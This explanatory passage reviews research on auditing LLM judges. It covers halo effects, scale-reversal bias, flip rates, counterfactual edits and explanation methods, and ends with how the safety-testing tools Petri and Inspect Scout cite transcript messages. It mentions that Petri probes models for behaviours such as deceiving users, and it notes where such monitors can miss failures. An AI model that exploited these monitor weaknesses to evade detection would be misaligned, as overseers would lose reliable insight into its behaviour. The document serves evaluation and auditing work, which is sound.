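
Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, applied the measure to four LLM judges (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B) scoring answers to 500 difficult user queries from the Arena-Hard-Auto benchmark. They converted R² into a bias score, √(1 − R²), which is 0 when the criterion scores fully explain the overall scores and 1 when they explain nothing. This bias tended to be much larger than a similar measure of how far reformatting an answer moved its score. These are old models and the texts were not service chats, so a company would need to measure its own judge. Still,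 the result suggests that a judge can score every criterion and give an overall score that does not follow closely from those scores.

When the value is low, nobody should present the criterion scores as the reasons for the overall score, though the overall score may still be right. The judge's score may reflect something important that the rubric omits, or a rule that the regression can't express. Feuer and colleagues attribute large bias scores mostly to structural weaknesses in the benchmark's design rather than to a particular judge's failings.

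R² also depends on how much the conversations differ. Suppose a judge's scores follow a linear formula plus random noise with a standard deviation of one point. If the formula's scores have a standard deviation of two points across the conversations, R² is about 0.8. If the conversations are more alike and that standard deviation is only half a point, R² falls to about 0.2, even though the judge scores in the same way. R² will probably be low for a contact centre where nearly every chat gets a 6 or a 7.

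A high value is also ambiguous, because the judge might form a general impression, settle on an overall score and then choose criterion scores to match. The regression would fit well even though the overall score determined the criterion scores. A good fit also doesn't show that the judge uses the company's weights, since the regression estimates its own, which may differ.

For the refund chat, the fitted formula is useful mainly as a comparison. If it predicts 6.1, the judge scored this chat much as it scores others, and most of the gap comes from how the judge usually combines criteria. If the formula predicts 7, something specific to this chat, or chance, lowered the score.

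The individual weights are less reliable than the prediction, because criterion scores tend to rise and fall together. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) includes a factor analysis of 12,000 GPT-4o judgments on Arena-Hard-Auto, which looks for a few underlying quantities that could explain why scores move together. Correctness, completeness and style all had loadings of about 0.8 on the same factor, while safety was almost unrelated to it. When two criteria are that closely tied, a regression can shift weight from one to the other and fit the data almost as well, so the data barely determine a result such as "style counted for 0.4".

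### Fitting the formula to people

A developer can also ignore the judge's own overall score and fit a formula that predicts the score people would give. *LLM-RUBRIC* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2024) does this for conversations in which an AI assistant answers questions about Microsoft's cloud software. Its rubric has eight questions about qualities such as naturalness, conciseness and citation quality, and a ninth about how satisfied the user would be, on a scale from 1 to 4.

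The method asks a language model each question in a separate prompt, so that one answer doesn't influence the next, and records the probability of every permitted answer. This distinguishes a "3" with a probability of 0.9 from a "3" with a probability of 0.4. A small neural network, the calibration network, takes these probabilities and learns to predict the human annotators' answers. Some of its parameters are shared and others are specific to each annotator, because the 24 annotators used the scale very differently. The final prediction is the probability-weighted average of the possible scores.

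The network was trained on 741 ratings of 250 synthetic conversations, then tested on conversations that annotators had with the assistants and rated themselves. It predicted their satisfaction with a root-mean-square error below 0.5 on the four-point scale, about half the error of the language model's unadjusted answer. Recalibrating only the answer to the satisfaction question helped, but the researchers judged that it still worked poorly. Most of the improvement depended on the other eight questions. The language model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the method's design is now more interesting than its exact error.

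LLM-Rubric computes the final score from the criterion answers, whereas an auditor can't assume that a free overall score depends on them. But the answers pass through two hidden layers, so there is no list of weights to read. Someone could calculate exact Shapley values for the nine questions from 512 combinations, using average answers in place of missing ones. This would take little compute because the language model has already answered every question and only the small network has to run again. The results might surprise the auditor, because the network learns whatever predicts satisfaction. If annotators happened to prefer long answers, for example, a poor mark for conciseness could raise the score.

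Hashemi and colleagues wrote their rubric by hand. SPUR, a method that Microsoft researchers introduced in 2024, derives the rubric itself from rated conversations. A language model reads conversations that users found satisfying or unsatisfying, writes down likely reasons, and condenses them into a short list of criteria. A language model then uses the list to score new conversations. The list is easy to read and fits the setting better than a generic one. However, the reasons are a model's guesses about why users were pleased or annoyed, and some may describe the customer's behavior instead of the agent's. For example, "The customer had to repeat the request" would be a sensible learned criterion, and M5 in the refund chat would meet it. That would help predict that this customer was unhappy, but the agent wouldn't learn from it what to do differently.

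### One impression, several scores

A breakdown by criterion assumes that each score measures only its own criterion. Human raters are known to violate this assumption through the halo effect, in which a general impression influences every score. In the refund chat, the cold reply in M4 might lead a judge to give resolution a 9 instead of a 10. Part of the penalty for coldness would then appear under resolution, and the weighted sum would count it there too.

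Halo is hard to measure because good work often deserves high marks on everything. Sunkavalli therefore fitted a statistical model that accounts for each essay's quality, each judge's severity and each competency's difficulty. The remaining errors on different competencies were still correlated, with an average correlation of 0.26 across the 12 judges and a range from 0.15 to 0.49.

Whether this is worse than human halo is unresolved, and the way that the study reached this answer is instructive. Sunkavalli had registered the analysis plan before collecting any data. The planned comparison set the judges' scores for Brazilian essays beside trained raters' scores for American ones, and the judges appeared to have more halo, by slightly more than the margin chosen in advance. Sunkavalli then had the judges score the American essays with the raters' own criteria, and the result reversed:

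| American essays | LLM judges, median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The human figures had been between 0.00 and 0.26 in the planned analysis. This analysis used the same human ratings but included the LLM judges in the statistical model. A vendor's halo figure therefore means little unless the vendor also supplies one for human raters, based on the same texts, criteria and analysis.

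The remedy has better support than the comparison. When six of the cheaper judges scored each competency in a separate call instead of all five at once, halo fell for five of them, and the median across the six fell from 0.31 to 0.16. This test was added to the original plan and used essays. There is no obvious reason why separate scoring shouldn't work for chats, though each call still includes M4, so the cold reply can still affect the resolution score. Some designs also make the judge commit to its evidence before scoring.

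Reducing the halo effect does not necessarily make scores more accurate. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three LLM judges on 5,003 text-criterion pairs, some from whole dialogues. In one set of runs the judges scored one criterion per call, and in another they saw the whole rubric. The study mainly compared these judges with decision models, and its conclusions about accuracy and shared errors were the same in both modes. Separate calls are worth using if people will read the individual criterion scores, but the case for them is weaker if only the total matters.

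The same study gives auditors a reason to be cautious when they ask a second LLM judge to confirm a score. On whole dialogues, the three LLM judges matched the human label exactly for 47 to 57% of the pairs. Individual human raters matched the average of their colleagues' ratings, rounded to the nearest level, 65% of the time. On an agreement scale where 1 is perfect, these judges and one decision model scored 0.61 with one another but only 0.35 with the human labels. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that noisy labels or a shared tendency to score low could produce this pattern. Either way, a second judge's 2 for empathy on the refund chat is weaker support for the first 2 than it seems.

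### The wording of a criterion

An explanation such as "failed criterion 4" also assumes that the judge compared criterion 4 with the conversation. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a classifier to predict a judge's yes-or-no verdicts from the text of the criterion, without the conversation or the answer being assessed. On medical conversations from HealthBench, its balanced accuracy was 80 to 88%, compared with 50% for guessing. Criteria that the judge marked as unmet tended to be longer and used words like "not" and "fails" more often.

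At least part of this has an innocent explanation. Some criteria are harder to satisfy than others, and a reader can tell which from the wording. For example, anyone who has marked exams could predict that fewer students will give the exact dose of a drug than will advise seeing a doctor.

Bagaria and colleagues recognized this problem and ran two further tests. In one, a language model wrote a pair of answers for each criterion, one meant to satisfy it and one meant to violate it. A judge that reads the answers should pass the first and fail the second. The judge did so for 186 of 493 pairs, or 38%. It gave both answers the same verdict in 219 cases, and failed the first and passed the second in 88.

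The other test kept the answer and reversed the criterion. The verdict changed for only 17% of the answers from one model and 32% of those from another. In most of the remaining cases, the judge marked both the criterion and its reversal "not met". That can be correct, since an answer that mentions no dose satisfies neither "gives a correct dose" nor "gives an incorrect dose". The test with paired answers is therefore more convincing, although it depends on another small model having written one answer that met each criterion and one that violated it. A person inspected the pairs, but some could still be ambiguous.

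The judge throughout was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. A stronger one would presumably do better, but the procedure is easy to repeat with any judge. If a judge answers "no" to both "the agent acknowledged the customer's frustration" and "the agent ignored the customer's frustration", the auditor has reason to doubt that either answer was based on the refund chat.

### The direction of the scale

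The numbers on a rating scale can influence a judge independently of what the rubric says they mean. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed rating scales without changing the criteria, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor. They then converted the scores back; on a scale from 1 to 10, for example, a reversed score of 9 becomes 11 − 9 = 2. A judge that follows the descriptions should give the same result on both scales after conversion.

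Judges also disagree with themselves when nothing has changed, so the researchers subtracted that disagreement. Their measure is

Δ = A(repeat) − A(reversed)

where A(repeat) is the share of items that get the same score in two ordinary runs, and A(reversed) is the share that get the same score after reversal and conversion. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, Δ was above zero in 34 of 35 combinations and exactly zero in the other.

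The benchmark closest to a service chat was MT-Bench, with 960 responses from multi-turn conversations, scored from 1 to 10. Gemma-4-31B repeated its own score 95.6% of the time, but only 62.3% when the scale was reversed. For GPT-5.4, the rate fell from 74.4% to 58.9%. High repeatability would reassure most auditors, but it may only reflect a judge's tendency to give certain numbers.

In a weighted formula, these effects directly change the overall score. If the reversed scale gave the refund chat an empathy score equivalent to 4 instead of 2, the overall score would rise from 7.1 to 7.7, even though the chat, the criteria and the weights stayed the same.

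In a benchmark of summaries, six of the seven judges were least affected on consistency, which a reader can check against the source text, and most affected on coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues hypothesize that criteria are less affected when they are easier to check. If so, the identity score should be steadier than the empathy score. But some of their own results don't fit this hypothesis. On another benchmark, safety was among the most affected categories despite fairly explicit criteria.

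Their remedy is to score each text with the scale in both directions and average the results. This raised accuracy in 17 of the 21 combinations of judge and benchmark with known right answers, but on MT-Bench the gain never exceeded 0.7 percentage points. Scoring twice also doubles the cost. For an auditor, the second run may be more useful as a warning, since a criterion score that moves by three points when the scale is reversed isn't a good basis for coaching.

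Other choices in the prompt also affect the score. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested ten reasoning models on single sentences and question-answer pairs. Changing only the rating scale shifted the measured bias by up to 0.93 points. In a task with yes-or-no verdicts, detailed prompts reduced leniency by 28.9 percentage points, while accuracy rarely changed much. They consider LLM judges broadly trustworthy in aggregate, but a single agent's score could still change a lot, which matters particularly if a bonus depends on a fixed threshold.

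### Do the criteria track what the company wants?

A company could use a published formula, separate calls and a judge that reads every criterion correctly, and still score the wrong things. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a Chinese matchmaking platform where consultants sell subscriptions to parents looking for a partner for their adult child. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60 chats by human consultants on seven criteria, and the researchers compared the scores with payment records. The customers in 25 of the chats had bought a subscription.

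| Criterion | Weight | Correlation with a sale |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out what the customer needs | 20% | 0.37 |
| Pacing | 20% | 0.35 |
| Empathy | 20% | 0.18 |
| Product accuracy | 10% | 0.16 |
| Handling objections | 15% | 0.14 |
| Brand consistency | 5% | 0.14 |
| Remembering earlier messages | 10% | 0.02 |
| Weighted overall score | | 0.27 |

Only the correlations for needs and pacing were statistically significant after correction for testing seven criteria. The overall score correlated less strongly than either one alone, apparently because the other criteria diluted it. With 60 chats, this difference could be due to chance, and the researchers didn't test it.

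The researchers also tried other weights. When they doubled the weight on pacing to 40% and dropped memory, the correlation of the overall score rose to 0.35. The idea for these weights came from an earlier pilot of 14 chats, so the 60 chats were partly a fresh test. But the researchers compared six sets of weights on those same 60 chats, and the best set in such a comparison usually does better on the chats used to choose it than it would on new ones.

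The pilot's comparison of scores and sales was misleading because it mixed human consultants with AI agents. Chats with higher scores appeared to lead to fewer sales, but all three sales came from human consultants, while the ten AI chats had slightly higher scores on average and led to none. The pattern disappeared when the larger study used only human consultants.

The study attributes the weak criteria to the rubric rather than the judge, and argues that a human using the same rubric would have the same problem. The evidence doesn't establish this, because only one judge scored the chats. Memory may have nothing to do with sales, or Claude may have been bad at scoring it. The scores on the strong criteria may also be circular. If a transcript ends with the customer agreeing to pay, a judge may conclude from that outcome that the pacing must have been good, which would be a halo effect.

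Sales are also a narrow measure of conversation quality. The buyers were parents making an emotional decision to pay up to 1,688 yuan, and a consultant can close a sale by pressuring someone who shouldn't buy. A company that cares about complaints, refunds or repeat customers would need to compare its criteria with those outcomes, and might weight the criteria quite differently.

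## What change to the conversation would have changed the rating?

An agent who got a 6 will probably ask what would have earned a higher score. Someone can find out with a counterfactual edit, which means changing one feature of the conversation, leaving the rest alone and having the rater score it again.

Deleting a message is a crude edit of this kind, because it compares the message only with its absence. The refund chat goes from 6 to 8 when M4 disappears, but the agent's real alternative to a dismissive reply was a better reply, not silence. Suppose someone rewrites M4 as an apology with a promise to check the payment, and the judge gives that version a 9. Now the agent has something to imitate. The 9 doesn't show whether the apology or the promise did the work, though, so the auditor needs two more versions (all the scores are invented):

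| M4 | Without apology | With apology |
|---|---|---|
| "On the website" | 6 | 8 |
| Promise to check the payment | 7 | 9 |

The apology adds two points with either reply, and the promise adds one. This fits the judge's remark about empathy, and a coach could start with the apology.

These scores describe how the judge reacts to a text, not how the chat would have gone. The edit leaves M5 unchanged, so the customer asks again in every version, but a real customer who had just received an apology and a promise might have waited.

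### What makes an edit a sound test

The edit should change only one feature, but adding an apology also makes M4 longer. A judge that rates longer replies higher would raise the score for any extra sentence. The auditor can check for this by adding a neutral sentence of the same length instead, such as "I have your account open in front of me". If that also produces an 8, the apology may not have affected the rating.

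The edited text should also read naturally and agree with the messages around it. If M4 said that the refund had already gone through, M5 and M6 would make no sense, and the judge might take points off for the confusion.

Finally, the auditor needs to score both versions repeatedly, as with leave-one-out. If single scores again have independent errors with a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two averages of n runs has a standard deviation of √(2/n). Ten runs of each version are plenty to detect an effect of two points. But the word "trainee" could plausibly have an effect of half a point, and the auditor would need 32 runs of each version for that to be twice the standard deviation.

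Yes-or-no verdicts can also change between runs on the same text. If a judge returns "yes" for a given text with probability p, two runs on that text disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 18% when p is 0.9. If the case was already borderline, a single flip after an edit is weak evidence that the edit caused it.

### Editing details that should not matter

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues used edits to look for unfairness in contact-centre ratings. Their 3,000 real transcripts came from 12 industries, and the 18 language models answered questions from a set of 30, balanced so that "yes" and "no" were correct equally often. The researchers altered 13 attributes that they considered irrelevant to the answers:

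- **Identity:** the agent's gender, ethnicity, religion or disability. For ethnicity and religion, one version changed only the name and another also added speech cues, such as a few words of Spanish or "Inshallah".
- **Context:** a header with the agent's past review scores, role and tenure, earlier coaching notes, the customer's status, or irrelevant details such as the weather.
- **Style:** how direct, polite, formal or emotional the agent's wording was.

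Claude Sonnet 4 checked that each edited transcript kept its original meaning. It rejected 20% of the edits for ethnicity and religion and 5% of the edits for style. Human reviewers then judged the remaining edits equivalent to the originals in 98% of cases with linguistic cues and at least 99.4% of the others.

The main measure is the flip rate, the share of pairs of versions that received different answers:

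flip rate = (1 / (P × N)) × Σ [Y(c) ≠ Y(c′)]

N is the number of transcripts, P is the number of version pairs per transcript, and the bracket equals 1 when the answers to versions c and c′ differ. A second measure replaces the bracket with |s(c) − s(c′)|, the absolute difference between two scores from 0 to 100. The researchers calculated it for the judge's confidence, its notes on what the agent did well, and its notes on what to improve.

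The role attribute had four versions, from a trainee of two weeks to a senior advisor of seven years, giving six pairs to compare. If a judge answers "no" for the trainee and "yes" for the other three, three of the six pairs differ. A judge that penalised trainees in one call out of ten, and otherwise never changed its answer, would have a flip rate of only 5%.

Flip rates for most of the attributes, averaged over the 18 models, were:

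| What changed | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Earlier coaching notes | 16.44% |
| Ethnicity, name and speech cues | 9.71% |
| Customer's status | 9.64% |
| Religion, name and speech cues | 9.24% |
| Past review scores | 9.00% |
| Directness | 7.63% |
| Formality | 7.07% |
| Politeness | 6.93% |
| Gender | 6.78% |
| Religion, name only | 6.25% |
| Ethnicity, name only | 6.02% |

Coaching notes had by far the largest effect. They came in five versions, from strong praise to criticism, which gives ten pairs to compare. With two possible answers, at most six of those pairs can differ, so a flip rate of 16.44% means that at least 27% of the transcripts, on average across the models, got a different answer under at least one of the notes, although some of this is due to chance. The notes also moved the improvement score by 25.61 points, compared with 14.93 for past review scores and 3.52 for gender.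 Some shift in the advice is defensible, since a coach might reasonably give more weight to a recurring fault, but last month's feedback has no bearing on whether the agent greeted this customer.

The closest evidence on the word "trainee" in the refund chat comes from edits to the role attribute, which moved the improvement score by about 8 points on average. Those edits changed tenure along with job title, so the study can't separate their effects. An auditor would have to change the header and run the judge again to find out whether it affected this chat's rating.

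#### Bias or sensitivity to wording?

The flip rates need a comparison, because some answers change without any edit. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues ran the models repeatedly on the original transcripts to find out how many. For three of the models they report:

| Model | Flips after an edit | Flips on a rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.41% | 1.33% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 10.57% | 0.00% |
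| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.88% | 9.00% |

The edits account for all of Haiku's flips but perhaps only a sixth of DeepSeek-R1's, although the two models look equally unfair in the first column. DeepSeek-R1's answers flip nearly as often when nothing has changed, while Haiku's never do. A company would fix the flips caused by edits by changing the inputs or the model, and could reduce the random ones by averaging several runs.

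The researchers' conclusion that the excess over the rerun rate shows systematic unfairness is too strong for some of the attributes. Changing the agent's gender moved the average confidence score by 4.1 points, compared with about 3.4 for rerunning an identical transcript and about 4.8 for adding details such as the weather or the state of the call queue. Some of the apparent reaction to identity may therefore be a reaction to any change in the text. The same doubt applies to the speech cues, which raised the flip rate for ethnicity from 6.02% to 9.71% but also altered more of the transcript than a new name did. Inserting neutral phrases of the same length would help separate the two explanations.

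Both measures also omit the direction of the change. A gender flip rate of 6.78% could mean that women got the worse result in every flipped case, or that men and women got it equally often. The first would be discrimination and the second unreliability, and an employee who appeals a score will want to know which it was.

Whether the style edits should affect the rating depends on the rubric. If a criterion asks whether the agent acknowledged the customer's concern, a judge that scores "I am so incredibly sorry to hear that" higher than "I see" may be applying the criterion correctly. The rubric for the refund chat includes empathy, so an apology should raise the score there.

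#### What helped

Choosing a more accurate model did not reliably lower the flip rate. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a low-effort setting of GPT-5 mini answered 79% to 83% of the questions correctly, but their flip rates ranged from 6.28% to 10.91%. Larger models within a family tended to do better. All 18 models date from 2025 or earlier, so a company should repeat the test on its own judge.

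Mayilvaghanan and colleagues also told eight models to consider fairness. The flip rate fell by between 1.27 and 4.23 percentage points for seven of them and rose by 0.26 points for Haiku. The reported improvements in the other measure, the average absolute change in confidence, are harder to trust. Claude Sonnet 4's average was 2.98 points without the instruction, and the instruction reportedly reduced it by 3.89 points. An average of absolute changes can't be negative, so the two figures must come from different data or use different units.

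A simpler remedy for the attributes with the largest effects is to keep past scores and coaching notes out of the judge's input. A company can also mask names, though dialect is difficult to mask.

### Finding candidates for an edit

An auditor can only edit a feature they have thought of. An auditor of the refund chat would think of the apology and perhaps the header, but might overlook the two earlier contacts in M3. In *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025) introduced CLoVE, a method that proposes such features automatically. They tested it on judges that label requests to an AI system as harmful or harmless, not on service chats.

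One of their examples is a cook's question, "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?", which a judge wrongly labelled harmful. CLoVE explains the label in four steps:

1. A separate language model, the generator, argues for each possible label and condenses its arguments into short concepts.
2. LIME, which deletes words and fits a simple formula to the judge's responses, finds the words that pushed the judge towards each label. Here "cut off" favoured "harmful", while "fish" and "cooking" favoured "harmless".
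3. Another language model, the verifier, discards any concept that the influential words don't support.
4. The surviving concepts form a rule: harmful *because* of cutting off heads and distressing imagery, *despite* the culinary context and genuine inquiry.

The "despite" half helps whoever maintains the rubric. It shows that the request included considerations in the cook's favour but that they were outweighed, which suggests adding an exception for cooking.

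The steps above don't test whether CLoVE's concepts are sufficient to flip the outcome, although Gajcin and colleagues say that CLoVE verifies this. The generator is a different model from the judge, so its arguments are guesses about why the judge gave its rating. Only the list of words from LIME links those arguments to the judge, and the verifier model decides whether the words support a concept. In the fish example, it kept "genuine inquiry", although "fish" and "cooking" do little to show that a question is genuine. Changing the request to ask how to fillet the fish would give stronger evidence. If the judge then rated the conversation "harmless", the auditor would know that the mention of cutting off heads had mattered, at least in that request.

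#### From single rules to a policy

A second method, GloVE, condenses many of these rules into a general description of the judge. It starts with a graph in which each point is a concept, and the points are grouped by the label they support. Lines connect concepts that opposed each other in the same rule. GloVE then repeatedly finds a cluster of similar concepts and has a language model propose names for it. A program called FactReasoner estimates the probability that each concept implies each name. GloVE chooses the name that the most concepts imply and merges those concepts under it, and the merged concept keeps all their connections.

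In CLoVE's explanation, a question about building a weapon in Minecraft was harmful because of the weapon, despite the video game context. GloVE might merge "weapon making" and "cutting off heads" into "violent acts", and the new rule would be "harmful if violent acts, despite a video game or culinary context". This rule is shorter, but it no longer records which context went with which act. It also applies only when the text contains a violent act and at least one of the listed contexts, so a violent request with neither context has to match another rule.

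Gajcin and colleagues measured fidelity, the share of texts for which the rules and the judge gave the same label. They compared GloVE with GELPE, an older method that builds a decision tree from influential words.

| Dataset | Granite Guardian: GloVE | GELPE | Llama Guard: GloVE | GELPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| BeaverTails | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
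| OpenAIMod | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| XSTest | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The highest figures are less impressive than they look because HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests are collections of harmful requests, so a rule that always answered "harmful" would agree with a competent judge nearly every time. XSTest is a better test because it includes innocent requests that sound dangerous, like the one about the fish. On XSTest, GloVE matched the judges for only 74% and 60% of the texts. GELPE agreed with Llama Guard slightly more often than GloVE did on XSTest, but its F1 score, which is low when a method misses most cases of a label, was 0.08, compared with 0.66 for GloVE.

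The GloVE paper presents its rules' robustness to altered text as a strength, but this can be a weakness in an explanation. Pasting unrelated material around the OpenAIMod texts lowered the accuracy of the judge, Granite Guardian, by 29 percentage points and raised the accuracy of the rules by 4. The rules no longer described how the judge behaved, so an auditor relying on them would have missed its failure.

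In the user study, 18 people from the researchers' own organization saw rules from either GloVE or GELPE and predicted the judge's labels for ten XSTest prompts. Those with GloVE's rules were right 60% of the time and those with GELPE's 58%. The difference, about two answers out of 90 if the groups were equal in size, was not statistically significant, but participants rated GloVE's rules as more useful (p = 0.04). No group worked without rules, so the study can't show that either set helped, and 60% isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing. Gajcin and colleagues acknowledge that participants struggled to understand the rules.

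### Causal graphs from chains of edits

Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, also begin with concepts, but they make the edits. They aim to draw a diagram whose arrows show which concepts affect a model's verdict directly and which act through other concepts. They studied Gemini 2 Flash, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B on medical descriptions, film reviews and a judging task in which the model picks the better of two answers to a Reddit question.

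The model under study first gives its own verdicts on the texts, which replace any human labels. It then proposes concepts that separate texts with different verdicts, and records which verdicts each concept supports for each text. With two possible verdicts, a concept can support the first, the second, both or neither. The method discards concepts that rarely support only one verdict.

Next, the model rewrites a text to strengthen or weaken the connection between one concept and one verdict. The method accepts the new version only if that concept changed as intended and no more than one or two others changed. If the edit fails, the model gets an explanation and up to five more attempts. The method goes through all the concepts 11 times, so with five concepts a single starting text can produce up to 55 accepted edits. A causal-discovery algorithm then uses the statistical relationships in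 this larger collection of texts to work out the arrows in the causal graph.

In one medical example, weakening the concept of light sensitivity turns a headache "that gets worse in the light" into a headache "since this morning". The edit removes the light sensitivity but also adds a duration. The second condition covers only concepts on the model's list, so it would miss this addition unless duration was on the list.

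Real judging criteria vary with the question, so the researchers built a separate graph for each of 76 Reddit questions. They then checked whether the concepts with arrows pointing directly to the verdict predicted it better than other sets of concepts did.

| Judge | Accuracy from the graph's concepts | Average of other sets | Graph's set in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 0.79 | 0.74 | 57.5% |
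| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.83 | 0.78 | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.64 | 0.62 | 64.4% |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50 and put a set in the top three about 12% of the time, so the top-three figures are decent evidence that the graphs pick out informative concepts. Beating the average is easier, because the other sets all lack at least one of the concepts the graph chose and some may contain very little information. Neither comparison establishes causation, since a concept can predict a verdict well without affecting it. The models also wrote and labelled the test texts themselves.

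The graphs should stay the same when the method adds more edits. On the medical descriptions and film reviews, the Gemini and Qwen graphs eventually stopped changing, while the GPT-OSS graphs kept changing slightly. The researchers didn't run this check on the judging task.

These graphs also cannot show influences outside the listed concepts, because the method assumes that the text affects the verdict only through those concepts. In the judging task, swapping the order of the two answers changed the verdict in over 30% of cases. Order may well have been the largest single influence on those verdicts, but it isn't a concept, and the researchers balanced it out by presenting every pair both ways. A graph for the refund chat could show arrows from empathy and resolution to the score and leave out the word "trainee" in the header, even if it had lowered the agent's score by a point.

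### Can a judge write its own counterfactuals?

The easiest way to get an edit is to prompt the judge for a change that would have altered its score. The judge's output is a prediction about its own behavior and may be wrong.

Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues' method accepts an edit if the concept changed as intended, whether or not the verdict changed too, so the accepted edits don't measure how often such predictions are right. The same model writes the edit and labels the result. If it mistakes a stiff formula for a warm apology, it will probably do so both times, and the edit will pass. The researchers acknowledge that such errors can spread through the process, and suggest checking for them with human audits or agreement among several models.

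An auditor can test the judge's prediction by making the edit and having the judge score the new chat in a fresh session, which doesn't include the prediction. Suppose the judge predicts that the refund chat would have scored 9 if the agent had apologised in M4. In the invented results above, adding only the apology gives 8, so the prediction was in the right direction but one point too high.

If the judge writes the new version itself, the auditor also has to check how much the judge changed. A judge could correctly predict a 9 after rewriting all three of the agent's messages, but the agent still wouldn't know which change mattered. If asked for the smallest possible edit, the judge may change too little, such as by inserting a "sorry" that leaves the score at 6. A useful measure of self-generated counterfactuals therefore includes both how often the edited conversation gets the predicted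 score and how much larger the edit is than the smallest one known to work.

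## What does a quotation from the transcript prove?

Several tools for reviewing AI test transcripts cite messages to support their scores. One rating the refund chat might write "The agent showed little empathy [M4]", with a link to M4. An auditor who opens the link can see within seconds that the reply is cold.

The link seems to support the whole rating, but it could be evidence for four separate claims:

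| Claim | In the refund chat | What can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The passage exists | The chat has a message M4 | A program |
| The quotation is correct | M4 contains the quoted words | A program |
| The passage bears on the criterion | The reply shows little empathy | A reader who knows the rubric |
| The passage caused the score | The score would be different without M4 | An experiment |

Reading M4 closely doesn't help an auditor check the last claim, because a judge that would have given a 6 even without M4 could have written the same sentence with the same link.

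### Petri

Petri is an open-source tool for testing AI models. A probing agent plays the user and simulates the environment, the model under test responds, and an LLM judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on dimensions such as deceiving the user. Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 and has since handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so two descriptions of Petri may refer to different versions.

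Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes the original version, in which the judge first extracted important moments from the transcript, with quotations, and then used them to write a summary and justify its ratings. The developers found that the judge invented substantially fewer details when it had to quote first, but they give no figures.

The announcement doesn't specify whether the judge assigned its scores before or after extracting the quotations. Even if it scored afterwards, it had the complete transcript, so passages it didn't quote could still have affected the scores. A developer could rule this out by having a separate model score the quotations alone, but that model would lack their context.

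The current documentation no longer mentions the two stages. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the judge reads numbered messages and gives each dimension a score and a justification that cites message numbers. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* adds that the judge also writes a summary and a list of highlights. The highlights include more than scoring requires so that someone can follow the test without opening the transcript. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that a highlighted message affected any score.

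According to the results page, only scores above 1 come with a justification, but the example on the concepts page includes a justification for a score of 1. On most dimensions, a 1 means that the judge found nothing wrong, so a transcript with a failure the judge missed may well get a 1. Without a justification, the auditor then has no link to follow.

Anthropic's *Scorer* shows that citations in the earlier version included the quoted text. The current pages describe references to message numbers instead. A program can search a message for quoted words. With only a number, it can confirm that the message exists, but the auditor must find the relevant words, perhaps in a very long message.

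A cited message may also come from a branch that the probing agent abandoned. The agent can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else, and the judge reads every branch. The model under test did write the message, but an auditor who reads only the final branch won't find it.

A genuine quotation can still be used to justify a score on the wrong dimension. Anthropic noticed that judges occasionally scored a transcript as "misaligned behavior" even when the rubric explicitly excluded the behavior in question, apparently because it was notable for some other reason. Adding dimensions such as "disappointing behavior" sometimes helped.

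In preliminary experiments, when the same judge scored the same transcripts twice, the two sets of scores typically had a correlation between 0.75 and 0.85. The announcement gives no figure for agreement with human labels. It recommends that users review a sample of transcripts by hand, and Meridian Labs advises them to look first at the dimensions that measure the quality of the test itself. If the scenario was implausible, even an accurate and relevant quotation may be weak evidence of how the model normally behaves.

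### Inspect Scout and Docent

Inspect Scout, which Meridian Labs built with the UK AI Security Institute, runs scanners over large collections of transcripts. A scanner is an automated search for a particular pattern. It can be a word search or an LLM judge that answers a question about each transcript.

Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner* gives an example in which a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's WiFi and the assistant declines. The scanner works in four steps:

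1. Scout labels the messages [M1] and [M2].
2. It asks a language model whether the assistant refused, and tells it to use the labels in its explanation.
3. The model explains that the assistant refused in [M2], and puts "ANSWER: yes" on the last line.
4. Scout saves the answer and the explanation, finds the label in the explanation, and turns it into a link.

The function that creates these links, described in Meridian Labs' *Custom Scanners*, matches labels to messages and does not assess the sentence around them. If a model wrote "The agent was warm and patient [M4]" about the refund chat, the link would still work.

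With the standard prompt, the model writes its explanation first, so the explanation can influence the answer but may not. In one of the custom examples, the model answers "Yes" or "No" before it writes its citations.

By default, this kind of scanner doesn't see system messages, which usually contain the AI system's instructions. A developer who wants to know whether an AI agent followed its instructions has to change this setting. The setting also helps an auditor work out what influenced the scanner's answer, because text that Scout removed can't have affected it. If the header "Agent: trainee" were in a system message, and nothing else in the prompt repeated it, an auditor using the default setting could rule it out as an influence without an experiment.

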